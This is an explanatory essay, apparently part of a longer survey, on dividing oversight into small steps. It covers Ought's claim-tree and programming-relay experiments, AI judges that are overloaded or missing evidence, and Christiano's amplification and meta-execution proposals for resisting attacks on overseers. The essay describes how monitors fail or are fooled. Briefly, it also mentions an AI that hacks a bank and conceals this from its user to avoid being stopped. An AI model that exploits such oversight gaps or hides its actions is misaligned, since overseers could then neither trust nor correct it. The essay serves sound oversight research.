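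If workers can recognise a correct answer, the supervisor doesn't need to count votes, because one honest worker on each step is enough. For a 99 per cent chance that each of 1,000 steps has at least one honest worker, the supervisor needs five workers per step if 10 per cent are bad, 17 if half are bad and 110 if 90 per cent are bad.

In the last case, this simple form would require about 11 honest people to do each step, and everyone would have to check many answers. Augustine and colleagues reduce the waste by assigning workers to a step one after another. Each new worker first checks answers from some of the earlier workers on the same step. If one of the answers is correct, the new worker keeps it. Otherwise the worker collects answers to the preceding steps and does the calculation. As the number of steps grows, the average number of times that honest workers carry out each step approaches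 one.

### Which assumptions fail for human steps

These guarantees depend on assumptions that are reasonable for some computer networks but often fail when people do the steps.

| Assumption | Human steps |
|---|---|
| The supervisor is reliable, and so are the stores that supply the input and receive the result | Fails if the coordinator is under suspicion |
| The supervisor knows the whole graph in advance | Fails if workers decide how to split the question |
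| The supervisor picks workers at random, and bad ones make up at most a fixed share | Failed on Mechanical Turk, where the first qualified worker to accept a task got it |
| Honest workers do their steps correctly and stay available as long as others need their answers | Fails because honest people make mistakes and leave |
| All steps take about the same time | Fails unless the coordinator designs them that way |
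| Any honest worker can check an answer quickly | Holds only for answers that are easy to check |

A coordinator can fix some of these problems by assigning tasks at random and storing answers so that workers can leave. Augustine and colleagues suggest that, because the coordinator handles so little information, a group of participants could jointly take over its role if no single person is trustworthy, as long as few enough of them are bad.

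Unreliable checking is harder to repair, and it does the most damage when many workers are bad. Suppose that honest workers always answer correctly and always recognise a correct answer, but wrongly accept 10 per cent of bad ones. Each worker looks through earlier answers in random order and keeps the first that seems right. If 10 per cent of workers are bad, an honest worker will keep a bad answer about 1 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent are bad, this rises to 47 per cent, because the worker sees many more bad answers before reaching a good one. A person judging whether a paragraph supports a conclusion could easily make more mistakes than this, and checking the judgement may take as long as making it.

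## Can people who each see one step tell a sound argument from an unsound one?

Ought ran two experiments on how well people make such judgements when each handles only a small part of a task. In one, judges assessed an argument one step at a time. In the other, programmers who didn't know each other passed unfinished problems from one person to the next.

### Claim trees about film reviews

In factored evaluation, each judge sees one step of an argument and the coordinator combines the verdicts. Ought described its test of the method in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a complete review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and Ought treated this opinion as the correct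 answer.

The expert then built a "claim tree" to support the claim, even if the claim was false. In the fullest version, called depth 2, the main claim rested on several subclaims, and each subclaim rested on short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the whole review, rebutted each step with further quotations chosen to undermine it. At depth 1 the quotations supported the main claim directly, and at depth 0 the judges saw the claim with no evidence.

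Some depth-2 judges saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. No judge saw more than about 600 characters of evidence, while a review might run to 5,000. The weakest step decided the outcome, so the coordinator accepted a main claim only if the judges found every step in its tree likely to be valid.

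Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgements. A depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps on average, and about seven or eight people judged each step.

### How often the judges were right

The judges gave percentages, which Ought combined into one verdict using a percentile and a threshold. If four judges answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent, so the step fails if the threshold is 50 per cent. A low percentile gives more weight to the sceptical judges.

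Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that were true. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall, the share of true claims accepted, while keeping precision above 80 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all claims that the method classified correctly.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
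|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim alone) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotations) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The first two rows include two trees that did not have enough judgements for the depth-2 analysis.

When Ought made the judges choose between true and false without evidence, they were right about 20 of 51 claims, no better than guessing. Any success they had at depths 1 and 2 therefore came from the evidence in the trees. That success was modest, because a coordinator who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time. At depth 2 the method was strict, rejecting 24 of 25 false claims and also 14 of 24 true ones.

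The results don't establish that splitting an argument further helped. The difference in accuracy between depths 1 and 2 is about two trees, and some depth-2 judges had more text to judge from. With 49 trees, the true accuracy at depth 2 could be anywhere from about 55 to 80 per cent because of sampling error alone.

Ought also chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, separately for each depth, so the figures in the table are the best the method could have done on these trees. At depth 2, the best setting was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23 per cent. The 1st percentile is practically the lowest answer, so one very sceptical judge, out of about 32 who worked on each tree, could reject the whole claim. Many true claims failed for this reason, just as a correct computation can fail an audit when the auditor has many chances to raise a false alarm.

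With a more natural rule, which used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60, recall rose to 0.50 and accuracy was 0.59. Two in five accepted claims were false. Accepting claims at random would have given a precision of 0.49.

The method was this sensitive because the judges disagreed so much about the same step. They also tended to believe the steps, since the average estimate was above 50 per cent for most of them, including those that the expert thought false. Hiring more judges would reduce the effect of the disagreement but not this bias. The judgements did contain some information. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its estimates, nine of the 25 false claims had at least one step that scored below 25 per cent, compared with one of the 24 true claims.

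Ought listed several reasons for caution about its experiment. Its employees wrote both the claims and the trees, and they had instructions to pick claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Claims not chosen this way could well have been harder to judge. The instructions to judges also changed slightly. Some judges saw more than one step of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements when judges said it had affected them.

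### Mistakes that nobody could see from inside a step

Ought reviewed the trees that gave wrong results under the 25th-percentile rule. It counted nine false claims that the judges accepted, although its reported precision matches a count of eight. In eight of the nine, the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One of these trees concerned a film that China had banned. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the world despite the ban. It had four subclaims:

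1. The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

A judge who assumes that all four subclaims are true will probably accept the main claim, even though none of them gives the reason for the reviewer's excitement. A person can be excited that a film is spreading without being excited about its politics, and this reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. To notice the gap, the judge had to compare the wording of the main claim with that of the fourth subclaim. The second expert had read the review and could have explained the gap in a sentence, but the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation stated it.

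In another tree the evidence was present but misleading. The claim was that the film is about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear, such as a mention that a character had graduated from college, but the second expert could not fit them into a 200-character rebuttal.

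A short rebuttal may not be enough. Suppose the quotations alone make the claim 80 per cent likely, or odds of 4 to 1, and the rest of the review contains six separate hints, each of which halves the odds. Someone who reads the whole review ends up with odds of 1 to 16, or about 6 per cent. A judge who sees only the quotations and a rebuttal containing one hint ends up with odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, and accepts the step, despite reasoning correctly from the evidence supplied. Asking ten judges would not help, because they would all see the same hint.

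Diffuse evidence also led the judges to reject true claims. Six of the 12 they rejected rested on evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small tree. One reviewer praised a film with a paragraph describing the small humiliations that its main character suffers. The paragraph is clearly favourable, but no single sentence in it is much evidence that the film is good. The experts' mistakes in writing claims and choosing evidence contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

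Ought suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims supported by quotations, and building deeper trees, but it had not tried either. The rebuttals would probably have exposed the gap in the tree about China, but someone who had read the whole review would have had to find the gap first. The judges, who each saw only one step, would then have been settling a dispute which that reader had raised.

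Ought hoped that people could eventually use trees five levels deep to judge claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) announced the film-review results to other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. One of them, Wei Dai, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive. He had found no newer report and asked what had happened to the further experiments.

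### Programming in ten-minute turns

The judges in the film-review experiment received arguments that an expert had already split up. In the earlier relay experiment, which Ought ran from September to November 2018, the workers had to do the splitting themselves.

The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both some mathematics and a working program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player saw the problem, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes a second player took over, with access to only the problem, the notes and the code. The relay ended when somebody produced the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

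The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four. They solved one, Prize Strings, in three attempts because each programmer built quickly on the last one's work. After 13 attempts at another problem, their answer was wrong only in the eighth decimal place.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem that involves counting the numbers below a certain size that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program kept a row of true-or-false markers for the digits, and one line wrongly set the marker for a number's first digit to false. If the markers recorded which digits a number had used, the program would have missed 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start. The line was still there when the last player finished, and Ought thought it had probably contributed to the failure.

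Each of the forty-one players had at most ten minutes, and finding the bug meant reading the problem, understanding the method and then tracing the code. If the reading takes eight minutes and the tracing takes five, every player runs out of time, and the next player has to start reading again. Adding players does not help unless one of them leaves behind a smaller job, such as testing the program on ten-digit numbers and comparing the count with one worked out by hand. Somebody could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

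One player's recollections fit this explanation. Sometimes the player opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading it. The most productive turns began with a self-contained request, such as to write a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some players began to label their notes so others could skip parts that no longer mattered, and some used their turns to tidy up.

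The low number of solved problems is weak evidence that the problems could not be solved this way. The players worked for 48 hours in total, or about seven turns per problem. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, so many relays stopped after about as much work as one person would have needed, and that work included time spent reading. Fifteen of the 40 relays had five players or fewer. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than ordinary work on such problems. It hedged because it had not made a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and it thought that players might improve as they learned to divide problems.

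### Do hard problems split into small parts?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay had failed as anyone who had worked in a company should expect. He thought people are bad at dividing up intellectual work because coordinating people and defining where one person's job ends and the next begins is a scarce and difficult skill. He gave the example of a business owner who asks a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. Wentworth called his post deliberately one-sided and said his considered view was less harsh.

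An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten people who constantly had to explain things to one another, until each understood much of what the others were doing. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, which nobody who knew only about lasers would have thought of. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

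Wentworth accepts that some work splits well, citing production lines as proof. He argues against a plan that relies on splitting everything, because one subproblem that people can't divide without losing something essential is enough to spoil it.

Several replies concern the relay itself. The players were new to the task and had not agreed on a method beforehand. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted before anyone played that ten-minute turns would be close to hopeless on one of the harder problems. He expected that problem to need more than 1,500 players and thought a 45-minute problem would be much more manageable. Shah was more hopeful than Wentworth about splitting problems in general, but both men expected roughly this result, so it does little to settle their disagreement. Shah also recalled that Ought had deliberately looked for the hardest cases rather than problems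 that were easy to divide.

Wentworth had also heard from a participant that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This account can be true of at most three problems, because the players solved only four and built on each other's work in at least one of them, Prize Strings.

Other replies concern the comparison with companies. In HCH all the workers are copies of one person, so they have no rival careers to protect. Wei Dai pointed out that economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, and asked why the same problems should appear without such conflicts. Wentworth answered that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and weren't competing for credit, but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

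Shah added that identical workers need to learn a method only once, so a coordinator could use a far more elaborate method than any company could teach its staff. Wentworth accepted this and replied that if so much depends on the method, researchers should be testing such methods on people now.

Neither of Ought's experiments could settle the question. In the film-review experiment, someone who had read everything chose how to divide the argument, and the trees were at most two levels deep. In the relay, participants had to divide the problems themselves, but they worked in a single line rather than a tree, and most of them took only a few turns.

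*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) takes a middle position. It concerns research on whether an AI system is safe, which includes questions such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Splitting up the research does not remove such questions, and experts may disagree about them just as Ought's judges disagreed about film reviews. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. On this view, the main claim about the Chinese film was a poor candidate for splitting, because the judges' step was hardly easier than reading the review.

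### Fewer verdicts per judge

Ought let each judge see only a few hundred characters and give only one verdict. More recent experiments with AI judges allow these limits to be examined separately, and the results suggest that the two have opposite effects.

In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) reduced the number of verdicts but kept the evidence the same. Their largest test used material from PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research by grading their attempts against lists of criteria. According to *PaperBench* (2025), a single list typically has hundreds of entries, and expert graders needed tens of hours to work through one.

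In one version of the experiment, a single AI judge read a whole submission and gave a verdict on every criterion. In the split version, separate runs of the same model each judged a smaller group of criteria but still received the whole submission. Splitting the work uses more computing, so the researchers added a third version in which a single run had the same computing budget as all the split runs together.

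The table shows how closely each version agrees with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task and AI judge | One run | One run, larger budget | Split into groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research replication, 116 criteria (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Legal work, with the full contract (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
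| Clinical trials, 22 questions (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

When a judge had too many decisions to make at once, splitting them up helped, but extra computing did little or nothing. A weaker model with the criteria split up agreed with the experts more often than a stronger model that judged everything in one run. The benefit depends on the judge being overloaded. Two stronger models gained nothing from splitting the 22 clinical questions, and splitting made no difference where each fact was easy to check on its own.

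In one comparison, Akinwande and colleagues obtained a higher kappa with 32 criteria per run (0.86) than with one (0.73). The larger groups also needed only about one twenty-third as much input, because each run requires reading the submission again. For a coordinator who has to pay people to read a long document, that saving could matter more than the accuracy.

Choosing the size of a step is a separate problem. The criteria in these tests came as a ready-made list, but a chain of reasoning has no marked divisions. *StepWiser* (2025), which trains AI judges of reasoning steps, sets rules for dividing it. Each piece should have one purpose, its lines should follow from one another without a break, and a new piece should begin when the reasoning moves to a new phase, for example from solving an equation to checking the solution.

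### Less evidence per judge

Hiding evidence had a very different effect in *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026). In the experiment, four AI judges had to decide whether an AI agent using software tools had filled in the right value, such as an account name. The researchers moved the correct value from the user's request to the result of an earlier step, where it was listed with seven wrong ones. The request now identified the right entry only by one of its properties.

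When the judges could see the earlier step, they scored the correct value higher than a wrong one in 92 to almost 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the judge. When the researchers hid that step, the figure fell to between 40 and 49 per cent, which is worse than chance. It was only 27 to 40 per cent when the judges could still see the wrong value somewhere in the text.

When the source disappeared, the judges favoured whatever had visible support rather than becoming unsure, as Ought's judges did when they read about "rich kids" and concluded that the activists were at school. A related test restored only the missing step, and all four AI judges then gave correct values higher scores. The comparison restored a different step of the same kind, so having more text does not alone explain the improvement.

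The judges also failed to accept some correct values when the evidence was in front of them. They accepted correct default values, which were stated in the tool description they could see, less often than values that appeared elsewhere in view. They seem to have been looking for a matching value to copy, and a default has to be worked out from the rule for when the user gives no value.

The way a coordinator combines narrow verdicts can also introduce errors. *iOSWorld* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a phone. One of its automatic judges checks each screenshot separately and counts a requirement as met if any screenshot shows evidence of it, so an agent that typed the right message and then deleted it could pass. This rule is the reverse of Ought's weakest-step rule, which let any one verdict reject a claim, and it tends to accept too much. A second judge checked the whole sequence and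 agreed substantially with human graders on 128 attempts. Of its 148 disagreements with them on individual requirements, 79 were too lenient and 69 too strict, so its errors did not lean strongly either way.

Sometimes even the complete record is not enough. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a written account can make a computer task look finished when the files or the database are not in the state it describes. A judge who has only the text can't discover this. The paper discusses letting the judge open the files, query the database or rerun the critical steps before giving a verdict. Similarly, a human judge in a claim tree could ask for the paragraph around a quotation. That would have been enough in those of Ought's trees where the missing context was close by.

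Judges who see everything can also be unreliable. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), when one debater was biased, people who explained their verdicts sided with that debater 62 per cent of the time. Results from AI judges only partly apply to people. A missing paragraph may mislead both a person and an AI model, since neither has the missing information, but there is less reason to think that people become overloaded at the same number of criteria as AI models.

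### Experts who each know one field

A coordinator can also divide a task by knowledge, so that each person sees the whole question but can judge only part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions that no single expert can answer. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem.

Such answers are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Suppose each question has *m* options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. When the system is right, its answer never matches the option that the expert ruled out. When it is wrong, it matches with probability 1/(*m* − 1). If *d* is the share of questions on which the two match, then

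accuracy = 1 − (*m* − 1)*d*.

If each question has four options and the system chooses one that an expert has ruled out on 10 per cent of the questions, the system is right an estimated 70 per cent of the time. This estimate is less precise than one from experts who know the correct answers, and the coordinator would need nearly four times as many questions here to make it equally precise. It also assumes that experts rule out each wrong option equally often. If most of the experts are heart specialists, the estimate will largely miss the system's mistakes about other organs.

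This solves a different problem from the one Ought set its judges. If the expert is right, a match proves that the system's answer to that question is wrong. Without a match, the answer may still be wrong, and in the example two-thirds of the wrong answers would go unnoticed.

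## Does limiting what each person sees make the system easier to audit?

Missing evidence misled both Ought's judges and the AI judges in later tests. Christiano nevertheless proposed showing each person far less than Ought's judges saw. He worried that some messages might turn readers against the people those readers should be helping, a danger the experiments did not test. If a person can only receive one of a limited number of short messages, an auditor can try all of them in advance.

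### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

Amplification is half of Christiano's plan. In the other half, distillation, an AI system learns to imitate the group of overseers, and copies of that system make up the next group. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two versions of the plan that are easy to confuse.

In the first version, a high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to handle an input. They may read as much of it as time allows, along with the answers to any subquestions they hand out. They accept requests in ordinary language and are mainly required to try to help.

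A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a finite set. This limit applies to the answers to subquestions as well as to the original question. The overseer can still use a pointer to pass on longer material without looking at it.

Christiano said he would feel fairly safe assuming that none of 10⁸ (a hundred million) questions contained an attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He did not know where between these numbers attacks would start to appear. Saunders estimated how much a person could see in each case.

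| Type of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any sequence of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The limit allows more words if the text is typical English, because most sequences of words never occur in typical English. Ought's judges could see 600 characters of evidence, or about 100 words. At the same rate, there are roughly 10⁸⁰ possible texts of that length. Those judges were therefore high-bandwidth overseers, although each saw only a small part of a review.

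### Why more readers do not help

Christiano uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. His voting method, reliability amplification, gives no protection when everyone reads the same attack. A person corrupted by an attack can also pass it on in messages to others in the group.

Christiano calls making a group harder to attack than any of its members "security amplification". Below some level of complexity, the group can't usefully split a question any further. He argues that if this level is lower than the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, the group can split every dangerous question into pieces simpler than that attack, so nobody reads an attack.

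An attack on the whole group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one member. Christiano hoped to repeat the process with groups of these groups, until attacks became too complex for anyone to find.

This works only if every question above the lower level splits into strictly simpler pieces and every question below it is safe. The group must also behave well whenever its members do, which is a separate problem.

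### Measuring how complex a question is

Christiano's measure of complexity starts with a well-meaning person who picks questions at random. This person uses a mixture of methods, such as writing down random letters or asking about something in their own life. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that they pick the question *Q*, its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 attempts has 10 bits of complexity, and each extra bit makes a question half as likely. A question that comes up once in 10⁸ attempts has about 27 bits, and one that comes up once in 10³⁰ has about 100.

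Half the time, the person picks a random question, imagines answering it, and chooses one of its subquestions at random. A subquestion can therefore be simpler than the question it came from, because different questions can lead to the same subquestion. For example, "When did [a] happen?", where [a] is a pointer to some event, could help someone decide whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

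Suppose each question has *N* subquestions. The person uses the special method half the time and then chooses one of the *N*, so a subquestion's probability is at least the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it, divided by 2*N*. With 16 subquestions per question, the divisor is 32, or 2⁵. A subquestion is therefore certain to be simpler than the original question only if the questions that lead to it are together more than 32 times as likely as the original, which means it must discard about 5 bits of information about where it came from.

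For example, suppose a question has a complexity of 40 bits and all the questions leading to the same subquestion are equally likely.

| Questions that lead to the subquestion | Complexity of the subquestion |
|---|---|
| 1 | At most 45 bits |
| 32 | At most 40 bits |
| 1,024 | At most 35 bits |

In the first row, anyone who sees the subquestion can work out the original, so the subquestion is not guaranteed to be any simpler. In the last row, it is at least 5 bits simpler than the original.

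If every round of splitting removed exactly 5 bits, getting from 100 bits to below 27 would take 15 rounds. With 16 subquestions per split, the full tree would have about 10¹⁸ subquestions at the bottom. No group of people could answer them all, but in Christiano's plan the trained AI system answers subquestions directly, so nobody has to work through the full tree.

Christiano was sure that this was not the right measure and hoped somebody would find a better one. The argument also depends on people splitting questions in a way that discards enough information, and a calculation about probabilities can't show that they would.

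### How a group can answer a question that nobody reads

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for splitting questions this finely. Each message contains text and pointers, which are written as labels such as [red]. A worker who receives a message can look at what a pointer refers to, start a new worker, send a message to another worker and see the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked.

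For example, a group can find the smallest number in a list as follows:

1. A worker receives the question "What is the smallest number in the list with first number [green] and remaining numbers [purple]?"
2. The worker asks a second worker for the smallest number in [purple], and gets the pointer [blue] in reply.
3. The worker asks a third worker whether [green] is smaller than [blue]. The answer is yes.
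4. The worker replies with [green].

The first worker has found the smallest number in the list without seeing any of the numbers. The second can split the shorter list in the same way, and the third can have other workers compare long numbers digit by digit. No one has to see the whole list, though someone eventually has to look at individual digits.

Nobody has to write a long answer either. The coordinator asks for the first character, then repeats the process on the rest of the text. It can break these questions down further until each worker only has to answer yes or no.

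Nobody can change a message once it exists. A worker who asks for a sorted list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old one stays as it was. Christiano chose this rule so that workers don't need to know who else is using a list before asking for a changed version. The rule would also help an auditor, who could examine every message exactly as the worker saw it.

To show how this might stop an attack, Christiano imagines a worker who fails whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, the worker who handles the sentence sees only something like "the sentence with list of words [x]", and other workers deal with the words one at a time. No worker sees the whole phrase, and nobody needs to know that it is dangerous. The attacker would have to make a worker write the phrase in one of their own messages, which should be harder, especially if workers vary their wording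 at random.

A misleading argument is harder to deal with, because somebody has to judge whether it is sound. A worker could ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] without seeing all three, and then examine a description of the reasoning instead of the argument itself. But an argument might be convincing at every level, so that the reader's reasoning looks sound, the check of that reasoning looks sound, and so on. Splitting the work further would not stop such an attack. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that passed every check should count as an attack.

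### How long the tests would take

Christiano estimated that a person who writes and tries out a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, can test about 200,000 a year. Testing 10⁸ questions would take 500 person-years, or ten years for a staff of 50. He suspected that people who deliberately looked for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who tested random questions. If so, 0.5 to 50 person-years of searching would find as many attacks as 500 person-years of random tests.

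The larger number, 10³⁰ inputs, is too many to test. At the same speed, testing them would take 5 × 10²⁴ person-years. Even a computer that tested a million inputs a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly two million times the age of the universe.

These estimates cover different kinds of test, and some support weaker conclusions than others. If an auditor checks every input on a complete list of 10⁸, can recognise any bad response, and finds none, then the list contains no attacks. If the auditor instead draws 10⁸ inputs at random from the same list, with repeats allowed, about 37 per cent of the list will never be checked.

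Random tests let an auditor estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are, as they do for ordinary errors. If 10⁸ random tests reveal no attack, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 inputs in 10⁸ are attacks. But if there are 10³⁰ equally likely inputs, up to about 3 × 10²² of them could still be attacks, and an attacker, who will not choose inputs at random, needs only one.

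A deliberate search leaves even more inputs untested, because searchers can test only 100,000 questions in half a person-year, or 0.1 per cent of the set. The search works as well as Christiano hoped only if the searchers can think of the kinds of attack that exist, and an attacker may be cleverer than they are.

A complete test must cover every combination of information a worker could see during a step. If there are 10,000 possible questions and 10,000 possible replies to a subquestion, a worker who sees one of each has 10⁸ possible inputs. A second reply raises that to 10¹², which would take five million person-years to test.

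Memory causes a similar problem. A worker who remembers the previous input may respond differently to the next one, so the auditor would have to test ordered pairs of inputs, and 10⁸ inputs can form 10¹⁶ pairs. The auditor would also have to use many testers, and an input that is harmless to one of them may corrupt another person.

### Replacing the person with a table

The coordinator can avoid the last two problems by recording one answer for each input in a table and looking answers up there from then on. The table has no memory and gives everybody the same answer to the same input, so the auditor can examine exactly what the system will use. Saunders points out that this is possible for any low-bandwidth overseer. Anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

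A table is enough for some tasks. In the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment, the 20 disks on three pegs had about 3.5 billion possible positions. A table listing the correct move for each position and previous move could have replaced every worker, because the strategy fully determines each move. But most human work also relies on skills that people can't put into words.

Wei Dai uses translation as an example of a skill that can be lost when each person's view is limited. Someone who has read many French sentences with their English translations may be able to translate a new sentence without knowing how they do it. They have to read the whole sentence to do this, so nobody in the group can use the skill if each person may see only a few words at a time.

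The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. A worker who sees only this word can ask another worker whether the rest of the sentence is about food. The group can therefore handle an ambiguity that somebody knows to look for, but it can't recover a translator's feeling that a correct sentence sounds rude.

Christiano called the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. After enough splitting, the group might know no French and have to look words up in a dictionary. He thought this loss could be acceptable if the group learned to use dictionaries, human translators and other outside sources safely.

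### Does the group still know how to be helpful?

*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai, 2018) argues that the same loss could affect safety. When people try to be helpful, they use what they know about others to work out what a request means and how to balance the person's wishes against their values. Much of this knowledge may be as hard to put into words as a translator's. A group that works only on small pieces would then take requests too literally and often miss ambiguities.

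Outside experts do not solve this problem. If the group shows an expert a lot of material, an attack in it may corrupt the expert, and the group will then learn from a corrupted source. If the group shows the expert only small pieces, the expert can't use their full knowledge either.

Wei Dai gave the example of an AI system that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user objects to this. Christiano replied that this would be a mistake due to incompetence, but that the system would stop being corrigible if it hid what it was doing because it expected the user to stop it. He did not need the small pieces to understand people well at the start. He hoped that a group made from them would avoid deliberate deception and learn to understand people as it grew. He called Wei Dai's argument a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his approach.

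The distinction limits what an auditor could certify. If Christiano is right, tests on the pieces might show that none of them turns a worker against the user, but the group could still make serious mistakes. Wei Dai later wrote that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible", but he still wanted to know whether an impoverished overseer could learn enough to be useful.

Christiano also asked why people should do this work at all. If training has to tell workers exactly what to do with each small input, they act as "human transistors", and a programmer could write the same procedure as an ordinary program. He gave two reasons for using amplification anyway. The first, which he thought was more important, is that a correct procedure might be far too slow to run, and a trained AI system could imitate its results quickly. The second is that even with small inputs, people can express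 much more than a programmer can write by hand.

### Can small pieces do everything?

The scheme depends on universality, the unproven idea that enough copies of a limited overseer, working together, can carry out reasoning of any complexity.

Christiano tries to define universality in *Towards formalizing universality*. Suppose a group estimates that a bridge will last 50 years and a computer program estimates 80. The group is better informed than the program if an observer who knew both estimates would expect 50 years, and would prefer the group's estimate on every other question too. Roughly, the group is universal if, for any computation somebody proposes, a large enough version of the group is better informed.

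The definition depends on the observer, because an observer who knows something the group doesn't will not always trust the group. A person who can translate whole sentences knows things that a group limited to small pieces does not, so from that person's point of view the group doesn't meet the definition. Christiano suggested judging the group from the viewpoint of a similarly limited observer. But then somebody has to decide whether that observer knows enough, which is almost the original question. He thought this was probably manageable but "definitely subtle".

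He still wanted to restrict what people see. He did not expect a group to be universal if its members could receive arbitrarily complex inputs, because some of those inputs would probably make them behave badly.

Critics doubted that science could be done this way. One considered people who each work on a problem for a limited time, and imagined a scientist who spends a week reading earlier findings and then has no time left to add to them. Several of Ought's relay programmers could have been in a similar position. In response, Christiano proposed spreading the knowledge across the group, so that each worker represents one part of a theory and nobody reads the whole theory. He thought this would work for any knowledge that people could write down formally, but left open whether it would work for other knowledge.

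Christiano gave about even odds that amplification, if it works, would use a small set of reasoning steps that people understand explicitly rather than a messier set learned from a person's behaviour. An explicit set would make verification much easier, because the auditor could analyse the steps themselves as well as test the answers.

### Recognising a cat from single pixels

Christiano thought a group could recognise what is in a photograph using tiny inputs, although this seems to be another skill that people can use only when they see the whole thing. In a passage Saunders quotes, he based this on a game he had played three times. Two players who can see an image try to convince a judge who cannot. One might say that it shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears, then support this by saying that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If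 the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it.

If the players halve the disputed area each round, they need only about 20 rounds to reach one pixel in a million-pixel image. Christiano believed an honest player could win quite easily, and that a group could classify the image by following the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels to ears to cat.

Three informal games are weak evidence, and the method depends on players being able to explain how two things differ. A commenter on Saunders's article gave the example of photographs of two people who look alike. Their friends can tell them apart at once but may be unable to say how. A player who can't explain the difference can't offer a chain of claims, even though the judge could check any pixel.

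### Finding the cause of a mistake

Limiting what each person sees makes each step easier to test but can make errors harder to trace. A programmer repairing translation software can notice that a translated sentence is wrong, then check the parts of the program that produced it until they find the fault. One critic of meta-execution pointed out that a group whose members never see a whole sentence can't do this, because none of them can tell that the translation sounds wrong.

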